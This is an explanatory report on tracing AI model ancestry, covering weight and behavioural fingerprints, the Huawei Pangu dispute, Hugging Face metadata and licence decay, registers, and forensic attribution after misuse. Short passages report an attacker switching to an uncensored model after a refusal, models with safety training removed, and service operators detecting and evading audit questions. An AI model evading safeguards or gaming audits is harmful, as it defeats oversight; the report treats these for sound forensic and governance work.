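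To save time, the toolkit first compares the technical descriptions of the two models, and it can classify them as related from these alone, without checking the weights. This fits poorly with Cisco's own definition, under which a shared design is not enough to make two models related.

### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

The American chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of models called Nemotron. According to NVIDIA's documentation, it built some on Alibaba's Qwen models, some on Meta's Llama models, and some on weights it trained itself. This makes the family a useful test of whether investigators can still detect a model's ancestry after another company, in another country, has trained it further and released it under a new name.

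Chang, Shah and colleagues carried out this test in August in *Models don't have passports* (2026). They work for Cisco and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models by their behaviour. Both firms sell products in this field, so they have an interest in showing that such methods work.

Cisco's toolkit compared the weights of 184 models, and VAIL compared how 1,159 models respond to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers counted how many of its nearest neighbours (15 in Cisco's catalogue and 100 in VAIL's) were Qwen models.

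| Documented origin of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen weights | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama weights | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| Share expected from the catalogue as a whole | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The Nemotron models built on Qwen had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected in Cisco's catalogue and 1.89 times as many in VAIL's. In both catalogues, the three groups ranked in the order expected from the documentation. The researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times and estimated the probability of such a clear ordering arising by chance at 0.00001 for Cisco and 0.00002 for VAIL. For all the Nemotron models combined, the ratios were lower, at 1.27 for Cisco and 1.46 for VAIL, and the Cisco ratio was compatible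 with no excess.

These group averages would be poor evidence about any single model. Even for the Nemotron models built on Qwen, only about three of the 15 nearest neighbours in Cisco's catalogue were Qwen models, though some of the others may have been Nemotron models with the same ancestry. Several of the models also belong to the same series, so there are fewer independent cases than models.

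The two methods differ most on the models that NVIDIA built from its own weights. These models look no closer to Qwen than expected in Cisco's comparison, but somewhat closer in VAIL's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make its models behave like Qwen without any shared weights. Chang and colleagues consider this possible but say their data cannot distinguish this explanation from differences between the catalogues or from chance. Heavy further training can also make a model behave less like its ancestor. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that one Nemotron model built on Llama looks closer to Qwen when judged by its outputs.

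Chang and colleagues distinguish similarity from descent, which is a fact about how a model was made. A fingerprint is only a signal that may help detect descent. They took the ancestry of every Nemotron model from NVIDIA's documentation and checked whether the fingerprints agreed with it. They did not discover any ancestry that NVIDIA had not disclosed. In their view, high similarity can prompt an investigation or support other evidence but cannot prove descent by itself.

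### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A 2025 case shows what can happen when accusers skip that step. On 30 June the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted the paper by Yoon and colleagues, which accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

The main evidence was the attention-spread method, in which a perfect match scores 1. The four correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. A high score is strong evidence only if unrelated models rarely reach it. A cosine of 0.927 between the weights themselves would be overwhelming evidence, because unrelated models score about 0.03. The same score is weaker evidence with the attention-spread method, because Yoon and colleagues found that most pairs among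 twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and that pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9.

Against that background, 0.927 is still unusually high, but much less decisive than it first appears. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models reach such a score. That rate matters a great deal when an investigator checks many possible parents. If one unrelated pair in 100 scored 0.927 or more, a model compared with 37 unrelated candidates would have a 31 per cent chance of matching at least one. If the rate were one in 10,000, the chance would be about 0.4 per cent.

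Later tests of the method point in different directions. Its strong result on LeaFBench suggests that false matches are rare. Chen and colleagues found less separation when they compared independently trained models with models of different sizes from the same series. The scores of the two groups overlapped substantially, even around 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. (That scale may not correspond exactly to the original correlations.)

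Yoon and colleagues had other evidence. The curves of known derivatives almost coincided with those of their parents. One of these derivatives was a model that Alibaba had made by converting a smaller Qwen model to a design like Pangu's. Pangu's feed-forward matrices also resembled those of Qwen2.5-14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025) on the news site TMTPost, critics pointed to a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code, though a developer can reuse code without reusing weights.

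Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its team had made key innovations in the design, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reports that Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code but said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

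HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where the group had posted it. The resemblance was a good reason to ask Huawei for its training records, but it did not support everything in the paper. The paper also alleged that Huawei had fabricated parts of its technical report and that the main contributors probably knew, but nobody can determine what they knew from a curve of standard deviations. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE as a model "of unclear origin" in the February 2026 version of their paper.

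Bin Adil and Aamir say this dispute is one reason they built modelDNA, which prints the typical scores of unrelated models beside every result. Anyone can also rerun the comparison to check the result.

### Distillation and close relatives

Distillation leaves no evidence in the weights because the new model, or student, learns only from the original's answers. Its weights start as random numbers or as a copy of a third model's weights.

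The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model on answers from its much larger R1. In tests by He and colleagues, this model scored 0.985 against a standard Qwen model of the same size. The fingerprint correctly identifies the source of the weights but does not detect R1, which taught the model to reason. Cisco's definition of descent covers both inheriting weights and training on another model's answers, so no tool that examines only weights can fully apply it.

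If a developer distils a dangerous ability into a student model with different ancestry, comparing weights will lead investigators to the student's harmless parent. They would need training records, or evidence from the student's behaviour, to find the source of the ability.

It can also be hard to tell which of two closely related models is the parent. Mistral has published several versions of its 7-billion-weight model, and a fine-tuned model may match two of them almost equally well. When the scores are too close, modelDNA reports a tie. Zhang and Goldstein say their method cannot yet tell which of two relatives is closer to a third. Wu and colleagues tried to find the parents of five distilled models from their internal activity. The right parent was always among the top two candidates but ranked first for only one of the five models.

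Most of these scores also don't indicate which model is the parent. The cosine between A and B is the same as between B and A, so an investigator needs publication dates or documents to establish which came first. The parent must also be available for comparison. If modelDNA finds no match, the model may be original, or its parent may be missing from the database.

Someone determined to hide a model's origins can defeat some of these methods.

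### The cost of a false accusation

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than missing a real descendant, so they set their tool's thresholds accordingly and describe every match as "statistically consistent with derivation" from a parent. Cisco's rule for ambiguous cases follows the same reasoning. A wrong match can immediately lead to a licence claim or security alert against an innocent developer, while later reviews and audits may still catch a descendant the first check missed.

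That reasoning suits disputes over licences and credit better than it suits safety. If a hosting site searches for derivatives of a model that has turned out to be dangerous, anyone can still download the ones it misses. The site could use a lower threshold for having staff examine a model, and require much stronger evidence before removing the model or naming a culprit.

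## Who keeps the records of which model came from which?

The people who upload AI models keep most of the records of which model came from which, and they do so voluntarily. States have promised to keep gun records for at least 20 or 30 years, but nobody has made a similar promise about these records. The nearest thing to a central record is an optional field on Hugging Face, which uploaders fill in themselves and nobody routinely checks.

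### An optional field

A model on Hugging Face can have a model card, a text file that describes the model and starts with a block of structured data. One line in that block lists the model's parent, or parents if it is a merge. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the site then infers whether the model is a fine-tune, a quantized copy, a merge or an adapter (a small add-on that changes how a base model behaves). Visitors can see the parent on the model's page and search for other models that list the same parent.

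The guide describes no check on whether the named parent is the real one. Uploaders can also leave the line empty or skip the card, since model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*. They can later delete the whole repository, including the card.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, counted 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025, of which 568,496 (29.6 per cent) named a base model. Six months later, the site had grown to 2,556,240 models. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, found a recorded parent for almost the same share, 750,495 models (29.4 per cent), although they searched several metadata fields.

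Some of the other 70 per cent are models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name, and others are undocumented derivatives. The field is empty in both cases, so nobody knows how many records are missing.

Records of training data are rarer still. Only 7.1 per cent of the models in the August 2025 count named a training dataset, which is where evidence of distillation would most likely appear. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this a problem of "hidden heritage". Someone who adopts a model often can't tell whether its safety behaviour came from another system whose outputs the developer used in training.

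Developers also make false claims about where their models came from. Bin Adil and Aamir describe two cases from 2024. Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Reflection-70B's promoters presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune until volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that they did not support the claim. Both cases were discovered because people with the right skills happened to investigate. Hugging Face could make such checks routine by comparing each new model's weights with those of its claimed parent.

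Demand for records that go back further than a model's immediate parent seems limited. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them. Only 27.9 per cent of the publishers and 31.4 per cent of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, and those who did may well care more about tracing ancestry than those who did not.

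### Filling the gaps

Uploaders who leave the parent field empty sometimes name the parent elsewhere on the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test on 2,055 derivative models with the structured data removed. A simple program guessed that the first model named in the remaining text was the parent. It was right for 54.2 per cent of the models, compared with 44.2 per cent for a machine-learning method that used only the network of links between models. The researchers already knew the parent of every model in the test, so the program would probably do worse on models with little documentation.

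People can also fill the gaps by hand. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, paid trained annotators 25 dollars an hour to record the ancestry and other features of 2,875 popular models, because Hugging Face's own data often lacked them. Nobody could do this for almost three million models, but these 2,875 accounted for 49.6 per cent of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. (Automated software makes many of the downloads of older models, so the models' share of real use may be different.)

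Longpre and colleagues also describe a growing group of intermediaries, who quantize or repackage other developers' models. One of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek's own models. If a few large intermediaries kept good records, those records would cover much of what people download.

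A third approach uses the configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. Most language models have this file because common software cannot load a model without it. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained a program to predict missing information from the names of these settings and the tags on a model's page. They applied it to 167,089 models that lacked a licence or a label for how they were derived. This raised the number of chains they could follow by method of derivation from 31,795 to 131,788, and by licence from 60,965 to 131,356.

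The links between parent and child models were already on record, so these gains help tracing less than they seem to. The program predicts what kind of change each link represents and which licence applies. It gives an answer even when the evidence is poor, and a predicted licence does not give anyone permission to use a model. The predictions are useful for statistics, or as suggestions that an uploader can confirm.

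### How use restrictions disappear

Some developers publish models under licences that forbid certain uses, such as surveillance or writing malware, and expect derivatives to keep those terms. Fine-tuning a model carries its abilities into the new weights, but whoever uploads the new model has to state the licence again. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measures how often uploaders do so.

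Researchers collected data on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. They extracted 1,033,781 links between parent and child models from the structured data, the text of the model cards and the models' names. To check the method, they used a language model to identify parents from the cards of 417 repositories. About 94 per cent of the method's links matched the language model's, and the method missed about 6 per cent of the links the language model found. But the method wrongly assigned a parent to about 31 per cent of the repositories for which the language model found none.

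A second program searched each licence for prohibitions near words such as "military" or "malware". On a test set of 200 licences, 96 per cent of those it flagged did restrict use, and it flagged 91 per cent of all the licences that restricted use. Xu and colleagues then started with the 1,916 models that had such restrictions and no recorded parent, and traced their 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps.

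The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. The fitted curve is

share remaining after *h* steps = (1/2)^(*h*/1.31).

With a half-life of 1.31 steps, the curve predicts that 59 per cent of restrictions are still shown after one step, 35 per cent after two and 20 per cent after three. If someone fine-tunes a restricted model, a second person merges the result and a third quantizes the merge, there is about a one in five chance that the last model's page still shows any restriction. The curve fits the data closely, although the measured shares differ slightly from it.

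The original terms may still legally bind someone who has never seen them. Xu and colleagues measured what the public can find out, and an investigator or a careful user would have to rely on that information.

Restrictions are often missing from the start. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85.0 per cent stated a licence but only 21.2 per cent had an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, but neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. More popular models were no better documented.

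Model repositories often fail to meet even the simplest licence terms. Permissive licences let people do almost anything with a work as long as they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three such licences and found both the text and the notice in only 3.2 per cent of the repositories. On GitHub, a site for sharing software, 74.2 per cent of the applications they examined had both. They suggest that the design of the sites may explain the difference, because GitHub users expect a licence file in every project, whereas Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label on the model card.

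### How many descendants can anyone audit?

Xu and colleagues also measured the share of descendants for which public evidence establishes which terms apply. A model fails this test if its own licence, or that of any ancestor, is missing or unrecognised. A merge can also fail if its parents have conflicting terms and nothing on record settles the conflict. A model whose uploader has openly replaced a restrictive licence with a permissive one can still pass, because an auditor can see the change.

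Only 38 per cent of descendants passed the audit after one step. The share was above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 per cent after six and 9 per cent after seven. These figures are not directly comparable with the 59, 35 and 20 per cent on the other curve, because the audit counts each model once, while that curve counts pairs of ancestors and descendants and can include the same model several times. This may be why more descendants appear to keep a restriction after one step than pass the audit.

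Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which no more than 20 per cent of models are auditable, and they place it at the seventh step. The horizon depends heavily on this cut-off. It would be the sixth step at 30 per cent and the first at 40 per cent. Most descendants are within a few steps of the original, so the low share of auditable models after the first step is probably a bigger practical problem than the collapse at the seventh.

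### Would compulsory declarations help?

Xu and colleagues simulated rules that Hugging Face could impose on models with missing or unrecognised licences. Under one rule, such a model would inherit the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under another, it would inherit terms only if all ancestors with known terms agreed. This second rule produced almost the same results as the first. A third rule would require every model to have declared terms. If a model had no ancestor with known terms, the site would treat it as restricted by default.

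An inheritance rule cannot assign licence terms to a model that has no licence and no recorded parent. If someone merges such a model with one whose licence forbids surveillance, nobody can establish which terms apply to the merged model. Mandatory declaration gives the unlicensed model some terms, and the merged model can then pass the audit.

The table shows the average governance horizon, in steps, when the site applied each rule to a given share of the models with missing terms:

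| Share of models covered | Inherit the strictest terms | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | more than 30 | more than 30 |

Mandatory declaration starts to work at moderate levels of enforcement, but the gain at 50 per cent is only one and a half steps. At 75 per cent the average is much higher, though results ranged from 8 to more than 30 steps depending on which models the site happened to cover. With complete enforcement, inheritance does just as well on this measure. Models without documented ancestors therefore matter most when enforcement is partial, as it almost certainly would be on a site with millions of uploads.

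The simulation also assumes that any declaration is correct. But an uploader who has to fill in a licence before publishing may pick the first one on the list, and the site's restrictive default is only a guess. The records would be complete, but some would be wrong. Comparing weights could show that a model's declared parent is false, but weights contain no information about the licence unless somebody has embedded it.

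### Records that software needs

To find out whether licence terms loosen in the same way elsewhere, Xu and colleagues looked at the Python Package Index, a public collection of Python software. Each package lists the others it needs in a form that computers can read. Starting from packages with the strictest open-source licences, they scored the licences of the packages that depended on them, from 1 for the strictest to 0 for permissive ones. The average fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three.

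Xu and colleagues conclude that openness alone does not cause the collapse they found among AI models. Their comparison with Python packages offers some support, since it shows that strict licence terms need not disappear. But it measures how strict the licences are, not whether anyone can audit them, and it leaves out packages without a recognisable licence. It therefore can't show how many Python packages would pass the audit that most models fail.

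The most plausible reason for the difference is that software packages need their records to work. If a Python developer forgets to declare a required package, the program may fail on the next user's computer, and someone will report the problem. A fine-tuned or merged model contains all the weights it needs, so it runs just as well if no one names its parent.

Adapters are more like Python packages, because they cannot run without their base model. An adapter's configuration file can have a field naming that model, which Wei and colleagues used to find parents missing from the tags. Their network contained 270,177 adapters, the largest group, along with 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges.

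Software could write the parent's name into other models' files too, and sometimes already does. Ajibode and colleagues' paper on missing metadata reproduces the configuration file of a model called rockchatbot, which contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small, apparently its parent. This would help when uploaders carelessly leave out the parent, though the line is as easy to delete as a signature file.

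Xu and colleagues propose more reliable records, such as cryptographically signed statements of derivation, licence information embedded in the weights, and a register that the hosting site maintains regardless of what uploaders disclose. They acknowledge that the technology for all of these is at an early stage. The register seems the easiest to start, since Hugging Face already receives the files and could compare them with those of likely parent models. It would still miss models that people share elsewhere.

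### A government register

Governments could keep records themselves, as they do for guns. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that each country set up a register of the most capable AI models and require developers to enter a model before they give the public access to it. A model would qualify if it met any of these conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
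- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens.
- It uses at least 10¹² weights at a time when it runs.
- Its training took at least 10²³ operations and it specialises in, or has shown dangerous abilities in, a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks.

Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and those who failed to register would pay a percentage of their turnover. Businesses would have to check that the models they use are on the register, so unregistered developers would lose customers. McKernon and colleagues also want each entry to state how open the model is.

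Under the proposal, a developer could register similar models as one family, much as American drug companies can register different doses of the same medicine together. A new version would need a full entry only if it clearly exceeded the earlier ones, for example by being 20 per cent larger. This would save paperwork, but it is designed for a company that updates its own models. The eleven kinds of information listed for the register in the proposal's summary do not include a model's parent.

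The register would therefore be a good source on the original models but not on their descendants. Most derivatives come from models far below the thresholds. A fine-tuned copy of a very large model might qualify, but every registrant would have to be a legal entity with a name and address, so an anonymous uploader is unlikely to register.

The United States took a step towards such a register in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on disclosing safety risks uses the same threshold, according to Chae and colleagues, so it also leaves out nearly all derivatives.

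### China's filing system

Since its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, China has required companies to file algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, mainly to prevent social disruption. McKernon and colleagues report that providers must submit their name, the field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of launch.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, extend the system to services such as chatbots. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Since 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has told developers who build an app on a filed model to display the model's name and filing number. This provides a short record of descent, which links an app to its model but does not show which earlier models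 that model came from.

The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to that public. Someone who downloads a Chinese model abroad, alters it and runs it there does not have to file anything, and neither does someone in China who runs an altered model only for private use.

### The EU's documentation duties

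The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in policing, education or critical infrastructure. McKernon and colleagues describe the database as mainly a directory of contacts. It classifies systems by use, so it would not show which model descends from which. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

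Since August 2025, Article 53 of the Act has separately required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on their models. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, also from 2025, includes a form for this documentation, with lines for the earlier models from which the provider made the new one and for proof of authenticity, such as a hash. A completed form would be much like a gun's manufacturing record, except that the public cannot consult it.

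But the Act exempts most open-weight models from these two duties. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's design and use, does not have to prepare either kind of documentation. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

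People who modify a model can also become providers, but they only have to document what they changed. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines say this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, would fall below this threshold. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, and for a model of the same size, computing power rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the extra training took about a quarter of the original amount.

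Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute, and quantizing or merging a model needs little or no further training. The people who make nearly all derivative models therefore have no duty under Article 53 to record which model they started from.

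## What is there to trace after a model is misused?

Police start a gun trace with the gun itself, but when they investigate the misuse of an AI model, they usually have only its output, such as a malicious program, a fraudulent message or an abusive image, and may never see the weights. What they can learn depends on the evidence and on whether they are trying to identify the model, the specific copy or the person who used it.

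| Evidence | Which model? | Which copy? | Who used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seized computer with the weights on it | Often the exact file, otherwise the family | The copy on the computer, but rarely where it came from | Often clear from accounts, files and prompt logs |
| A service that investigators can query | Usually the family | Unknown, unless each recipient's copy has its own mark | The operator, if the hosting company has records |
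| Text, code or images alone | Sometimes the developer or the family | Unknown | Unknown without other traces, such as an account or a server |

A gun's serial number helps to answer all three questions, but for a public AI model investigators need separate evidence for each.

### A seized computer

If police find weights on a suspect's computer, they can calculate the file's hash and look for the same hash on a hosting site. If somebody has altered the file, police can instead compare its weights with those of known models.

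Criminals may prefer versions with the safety training removed, but removing it does not necessarily hide which model a version came from. Xu and Sheng tested two such versions with their fingerprint, which measures how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. The similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, but unrelated models scored below 0.1.

The computer may also contain a record of what its owner asked a model to do. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected many logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on attackers' own machines. In one case, a model refused a task, so the attacker switched to an uncensored version, which completed it.

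A log like this connects a person, a model and an act, which no fingerprint can do. The logs in the Talos collection come from tools that use models in the cloud. Someone who runs an open model at home may use software that keeps no logs, or may delete the logs. Police also have to find the computer before they can read its logs, and by then they usually have a suspect.

### Questioning an unknown service

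Investigators can sometimes query a service, such as a website selling a chatbot that writes phishing emails, but cannot see its model weights. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a way to test whether such a service runs a relative of a known model. The test uses multiple-choice questions, which limit the answers to A, B, C or D, because a model could otherwise word the same answer in many ways.

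They put 3,000 questions from a public exam for language models to the known model, and look for questions on which it:

- gives the same answer when the options appear in a different order;
- clearly prefers that answer to the others;
- is wrong;
- usually disagrees with an unrelated model.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a match than shared correct answers. The 40 best questions then go to the unknown service in four different orders, which makes 160 queries. The score is the share of the 160 answers that match the known model's.

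In one example, the known model was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its chat version matched its answers on 39 of the 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which has the same developer but a different origin, matched on 10, the average expected from random guessing. The gap was much smaller with 40 randomly chosen questions, where the chat version matched on 32 and Qwen3-1.7B on 21.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. At a threshold that allowed 1 per cent false matches, the method found 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. The best of four earlier methods found 19.4 per cent, mostly because it failed when services put users' questions into a different format. When all the models received questions in the same plain format, the best earlier method found 81.6 per cent and the new one 89.8 per cent. The new method also worked well after changes that an operator might make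 without changing the weights, such as telling the model to play a role.

A false-match rate of 1 per cent is still high for a wide search. Suppose investigators test 10,000 services, of which 100 run a relative of a dangerous model. They would find about 88 of the 100 and wrongly match 99 of the other 9,900, so fewer than half of the matches would be right. Zhang and colleagues say the score should not be the only basis for an accusation.

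They also assume that the operator is not trying to evade the test. An operator who recognised the questions could block them or change the answers. Keeping the questions private would make this harder.

Other methods use extra information that some services provide. Wu and colleagues sent 250 prompts to each model and compared the five most likely next tokens. Two models from the same family scored higher than two from different families 87 per cent of the time. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested a simpler fingerprint based on the token counts that services report. The fingerprint made no errors on the pairs of models used to develop it. On new pairs, the researchers got usable data for only half, and the fingerprint detected half of the related pairs in that group. Published accuracy figures for any of these methods may therefore be too high if researchers tuned and tested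 the method on the same models.

Investigators may also want to check whether an operator is running the open model it claims to run. An operator who spots test questions can send them to that model and use a different one to answer everyone else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this by using prompts that look like ordinary users' prompts and sending each only once.

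### A test with an exact error rate

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which a model saw its training texts to calculate the probability of a chance match. Language models remember texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the texts at random, so a model trained independently should show no trace of that order.

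The developer takes a sample of *n* training texts and measures how likely the unknown model finds each one. The next step is to calculate the rank correlation *ρ* between these likelihoods and the texts' positions in the training order. If the model is unrelated, the quantity

*t* = *ρ* × √((*n* − 2)/(1 − *ρ*²))

follows a known statistical distribution, which gives the probability of a result at least this high by chance.

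The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 10,000 texts gives a *t* of about 1, which an unrelated model would reach one time in six. A million texts give a *t* of about 10, which an unrelated model would reach with a probability below 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open research models, Pythia and OLMo. The probability was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The tests used 100,000 tokens of text for each Pythia model and 5 million for each OLMo model, far more than 160 short questions. Three of the models that largely escaped detection had also become much worse at predicting text.

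The test also found an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped. Its developers say they trained the model on a collection of texts without duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that they used the version with duplicates.

The test is harder when a service returns text without probabilities, but the researchers could still get low p-values by estimating the missing probabilities from the model's answers. The main obstacle is that the test requires the training texts in the order the model saw them, which many developers keep secret even when they publish their weights. Police would need the developer's help, much as they need a factory's production records to trace a gun. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result.

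### Text, code and images

Investigators often have only a model's output. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that frontier models are now good at recognising who wrote a text. They generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers, showed each text to other models, and asked them, without a list of candidates, which model had written it.

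The best of these, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 99.8 per cent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for 35.1 per cent of texts from the other eight developers, which include the makers of the leading open-weight models. It named the exact model for 10.7 per cent of all texts, and for only one of the 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

Some of the errors would send investigators to the wrong company. The three best detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suspect distillation, since a model trained on Claude's answers may pick up its style. Anthropic has accused the makers of both models of distilling Claude. If an investigator mistook a Kimi K3 text for Claude's and asked Anthropic which account had generated it, Anthropic would have no record of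 the text.

A detector trained for the task does better when it chooses among a few known model families. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model into five versions, each imitating one family, and checked which version assigned the highest probability to a given text of 90 to 220 words.

| What was new to the detector | Correct family |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7% |
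| The kind of text | 98.0% |
| The version of the model | 84.3% |
| Both | 74.3% |

Investigators would usually face the last case, because new versions appear constantly and a detector will not have been trained on text from the next fraud. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, so a result that is right 74.3 per cent of the time is a useful lead but weak evidence in court. The method also identified the teacher of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tested. It can therefore reveal a relationship that comparing weights misses, but it may identify the teacher instead of the model that wrote the text.

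Kuditipudi and colleagues also have two tests that need only text. One finds phrases shared with the developer's training data and checks whether more of them come from late in training. With 640,000 tokens from an unmodified model, the median probability of a chance result was 0.30, and it fell to 0.002 only with 6.4 million tokens. The researchers consider this test infeasible for short texts such as social media posts, though it could help estimate how much of a whole platform's text comes from one model.

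The other test needs only a few hundred tokens, but the developer has to repeat the last part of training several times with the data in a different order. On a model with 7 billion weights, 640 tokens gave a median probability of about 0.001, although a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments with very small models, the test stopped working once the models had been fine-tuned on about 1 per cent as many documents as they were originally trained on.

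Code is harder to attribute because programmers test it, reformat it and delete parts of it. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore tests only whether most of the samples in a collection came from a particular model. In practice, investigators may be able to establish only that AI was involved. The security company Huntress recovered a script from a break-in on 3 June 2026 by an attacker using stolen login details. According to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026), the signs of AI included a placeholder server name, needless backup methods and too many colours on the screen. Many models write code with these features, and the article does not name a specific model.

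An image may contain metadata or an invisible watermark that identifies the tool that made it. But the UK AI Security Institute says people can remove both, so an image without them could have come from any model. This matters because altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, according to Casper and colleagues.

Text written by a person can sometimes reveal its author. Without any list of suspects, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31 per cent of recent comments on the discussion site Reddit. Across the recent public texts that Desai and colleagues tested, 87 per cent of its answers were right when it reported at least 25 per cent confidence. It can identify only people whose writing it has seen before, and it does poorly with AI-generated text. A fraudster who lets a model write the messages therefore hides their own style.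 The prompts in a recovered log are human writing and might identify the fraudster, but Desai and colleagues did not test prompts.

### Malware that asked Qwen for instructions

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The emails appeared to come from a ministry official and carried a malicious program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from the government agency that runs CERT-UA, the program used a language model to turn written descriptions into computer commands. It gathered information about the infected machine, searched it for documents and sent them to the attackers.

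SSSCIP does not name the model, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that CERT-UA identified it as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The malware used the model through Hugging Face's online service. Investigators didn't need a fingerprint to identify it, because they had the program, and a program that uses such a service has to specify the model. Splunk's *Analytics Story* advises companies to watch for these requests, because few office computers have any reason to contact Hugging Face.

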